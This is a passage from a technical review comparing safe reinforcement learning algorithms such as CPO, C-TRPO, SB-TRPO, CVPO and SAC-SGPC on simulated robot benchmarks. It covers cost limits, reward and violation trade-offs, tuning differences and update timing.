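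Safe reward replaces the return with 0 when there is a violation, which raises the average if the return was negative. Violations therefore slightly improved the scores of CPO and C-TRPO. This does not change the ranking here, but safe reward is a sensible measure only for agents that earn positive reward.

In videos of the trained policies, CPO and C-TRPO moved back and forth near the centre of the circle in Car Circle and rarely reached the boundary. In Car Goal, they stayed away from the area containing the goal and hazards, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian headed for the goal but were reckless around hazards.

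The cause is probably recovery, since the angle analysis in Car Circle showed that most CPO and C-TRPO updates did little or nothing to raise reward. The angles alone do not prove this, because an ordinary CPO step can also lower reward when the policy is well above the limit. But with a limit of zero, recovery is the more likely explanation, since a single recorded violation puts the policy over it.

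CPO did succeed in Hopper Velocity, where it completed every episode without a violation and had a safe reward of 880, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO. FOCOPS reached 970 in the same task, and its share of violation-free episodes also rounds to 100 per cent. Staying under a speed limit is evidently easier to learn than avoiding hazards whose positions change.

### Why C-TRPO does well in one test and badly in the other

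The cost limit is the main difference between the tests, because a limit of zero leaves no margin for C-TRPO's barrier. CPO needs no margin and can go back to improving reward after a batch with no violations. This may explain why C-TRPO had a safe reward of only 4.2 in Hopper Velocity, while CPO had 880. In the C-TRPO paper's tests, which used a positive limit, C-TRPO earned about 1,670 in Hopper, nearly the same as CPO.

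Wagner and colleagues also ran C-TRPO with a limit of 15. In Point Goal, its safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its share of violation-free episodes fell from 88 to 66 per cent, which put it close to SB-TRPO. In Car Circle, its safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11, above SB-TRPO's 7.5, but only 69 per cent of its episodes were violation-free, compared with 99 per cent for SB-TRPO.

In Swimmer Velocity, relaxing the limit to 15 reduced the share of episodes that C-TRPO completed without a violation from 97 per cent to less than 1 per cent. An agent that briefly breaks the speed limit in every episode can meet an average limit of 15 and still fail a test that counts violation-free episodes.

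The mix of tasks also affects the results. C-TRPO gains most over CPO on tasks with speed limits, which make up half of the C-TRPO benchmark but only two of the seven tasks in the SB-TRPO benchmark.

In both studies, the researchers tested a method of their own. Milosevic and colleagues chose C-TRPO's barrier function because it performed better in their experiments. Wagner and colleagues chose SB-TRPO's safety setting, β, after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, and ran the other methods with a software library's default settings. SB-TRPO could use up to 50 conjugate gradient iterations per linear system, while CPO and C-TRPO had 15. This difference could affect the results, since Yang and colleagues found that too few iterations made PCPO less safe.

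SB-TRPO's score depends heavily on how it estimates advantages. The main results come from a version without critics, which uses only recorded returns. Adding critics at the same β raised its safe reward in Point Goal from 1.6 to 5.0 but lowered the share of violation-free episodes from 68 to 51 per cent. Raising β to 0.8 then brought both figures back to about their original values. A single pair of scores therefore reflects only one of a range of possible trade-offs between reward and safety.

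### GUARD and the effect of tuning

The GUARD benchmark also sets the target cost to zero, but it covers a wider range of robots, including drones and robot arms. Zhao and colleagues compared CPO and PCPO with three methods they class as Lagrangian and two that correct unsafe actions before the agent takes them. Every method used TRPO for reward updates and networks of the same size, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separately developed programs.

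No method eliminated violations. Overall, the Lagrangian group was the safest, followed by CPO and PCPO. CPO kept its reward close to that of unconstrained TRPO but became less safe as the robots grew more complex. It also struggled in a task where the robot had to follow several moving targets. PCPO's projection made the drone much safer, but with other robots it often raised the safety cost slightly, and with a six-jointed arm it lowered reward without improving safety.

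These results support the 2019 finding that Lagrangian methods control cost better than CPO. They seem to conflict with Wagner and colleagues' argument that Lagrangian methods are unreliable at a cost limit of zero, where the multiplier can only rise. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Zhao and colleagues adjusted the multiplier's learning rate for the best performance, while Wagner and colleagues kept the library's defaults. Even after tuning, the Lagrangian methods lost a lot of reward with some robots and struggled to learn the tasks with robot arms.

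In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues report that most methods behaved more safely when the hazards began to chase the robot. But they divide each method's cost by TRPO's, so a lower ratio does not necessarily mean safer behavior. For example, if TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 20 and another method's rises from 5 to 8, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4 even though both agents cause more harm.

### A recent test that includes CVPO

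The benchmarks for C-TRPO, SB-TRPO and GUARD leave out CVPO, but a more recent test by Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, includes it. Their method adds a step to off-policy primal-dual training. When the cost critic predicts that an action would exceed the limit, the algorithm samples nearby actions, looks for one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards it.

The main comparison tested two new versions of this method, including SAC-SGPC, against CVPO and four off-policy primal-dual methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Each method was trained with five seeds, and the resulting policies were tested over 500 episodes. A separate comparison gave CPO and CUP the same number of steps. The table shows results for SAC-SGPC, CVPO and CPO with a cost limit of 25.

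| Task | Steps (millions) | CVPO reward | CVPO cost | CPO reward | CPO cost | SAC-SGPC reward | SAC-SGPC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 1,659 | 10.7 | 2,369 | 35.2 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,988 | 19.2 | 1,802 | 30.4 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
| Hopper | 1 | 1,244 | 10.8 | 1,105 | 61.1 | 1,121 | 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 2,144 | 14.8 | 1,520 | 44.9 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 3,006 | 2.1 | 5,393 | 1.7 | 6,006 | 0.0 |
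| PointGoal | 3 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| CarGoal | 3 | 34.3 | 23.5 | 12.1 | 29.6 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| PointButton | 3 | 32.4 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

CVPO met the limit in seven of the eight tasks and exceeded it by 0.1 in the other, while CPO exceeded it in six. But the training budget was very small for an on-policy method like CPO, as the SGPC paper acknowledges. When Belouadah and colleagues trained CPO for 10 million steps in PointGoal, it reached a reward of 22.6, compared with 7.1 after 3 million steps in this test.

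The off-policy primal-dual methods are a better comparison for CVPO, since they also reuse stored data. They earned rewards similar to CVPO's in the three navigation tasks, so CVPO's high scores there do not depend on treating control as inference. CVPO stayed within the cost limit more reliably. The four primal-dual baselines each exceeded it in two to four tasks, and one had an average cost of 195 in HalfCheetah. The original CVPO experiments found the same advantage, and researchers promoting a rival method have now reproduced it.

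CVPO was less reliable with tighter cost limits, which the researchers tested on four of the tasks. It met a limit of 5 in three of them and a limit of 15 in two. Its costs also varied widely between episodes. In PointGoal, with a limit of 25, their standard deviation was 25.3, about as large as their average.

SAC-SGPC had a lower cost than CVPO in all eight tasks and a higher reward in four. The method is new, and these comparisons include no independent tests of it. The study also does not include C-TRPO, SB-TRPO or FOCOPS.

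### Computing cost

Wagner and colleagues timed the updates of each method in Point Goal and found that gradient-only methods were slower, even though researchers often favour them for avoiding the Fisher matrix H. The table shows the time per epoch of 20,000 steps relative to CPO.

| Method | Update time relative to CPO |
|---|---|
| SB-TRPO without critics | 0.04 |
| C-TRPO | 0.5 |
| PCPO | 0.9 |
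| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.9 |
| CPO | 1 |
| SB-TRPO with critics | 1.2 |
| FOCOPS | 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11 |
| CUP | 13 |

Most of these differences in update time probably come from training the critics. SB-TRPO solves the same two linear systems with or without critics, but removing the critics cut its update time by about 97 per cent. Working with H therefore takes very little time for a network this small.

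The critic settings fit this explanation. FOCOPS trained its critics for 40 rounds per epoch in batches of 64, while CPO used 10 rounds in batches of 128. If each round covers all the data, FOCOPS made eight times as many critic updates, which matches the difference in total time. C-TRPO used batches of 256, which would halve the number of critic updates compared with CPO and also matches its measured time. The table therefore provides little evidence about whether first-order or second-order policy updates are faster.

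Wagner and colleagues did not time CVPO. Its updates take more computation than simple primal-dual ones, but it reuses data, which can still save time overall if running the simulator or robot is the slowest part of training.

### Small networks and simulated robots

Wagner et al. and Zhao et al. both used policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. In Point Goal, which has 60 observation values and two controls, such a network has only about 8,200 parameters. The timing results may not carry over to much larger networks, where each product with H takes longer and an accurate solution may need more iterations.

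All of these benchmarks run in simulation. A simulator can repeat a collision thousands of times without damage, and it records and labels every violation correctly. On a physical robot, the sensors may miss a near collision, and damage can end the experiment.

Kim and Oh's TRC experiment used a physical robot only to run policies they had already trained in simulation, so it did not test whether CPO or TRC could keep a robot safe while it was still learning.
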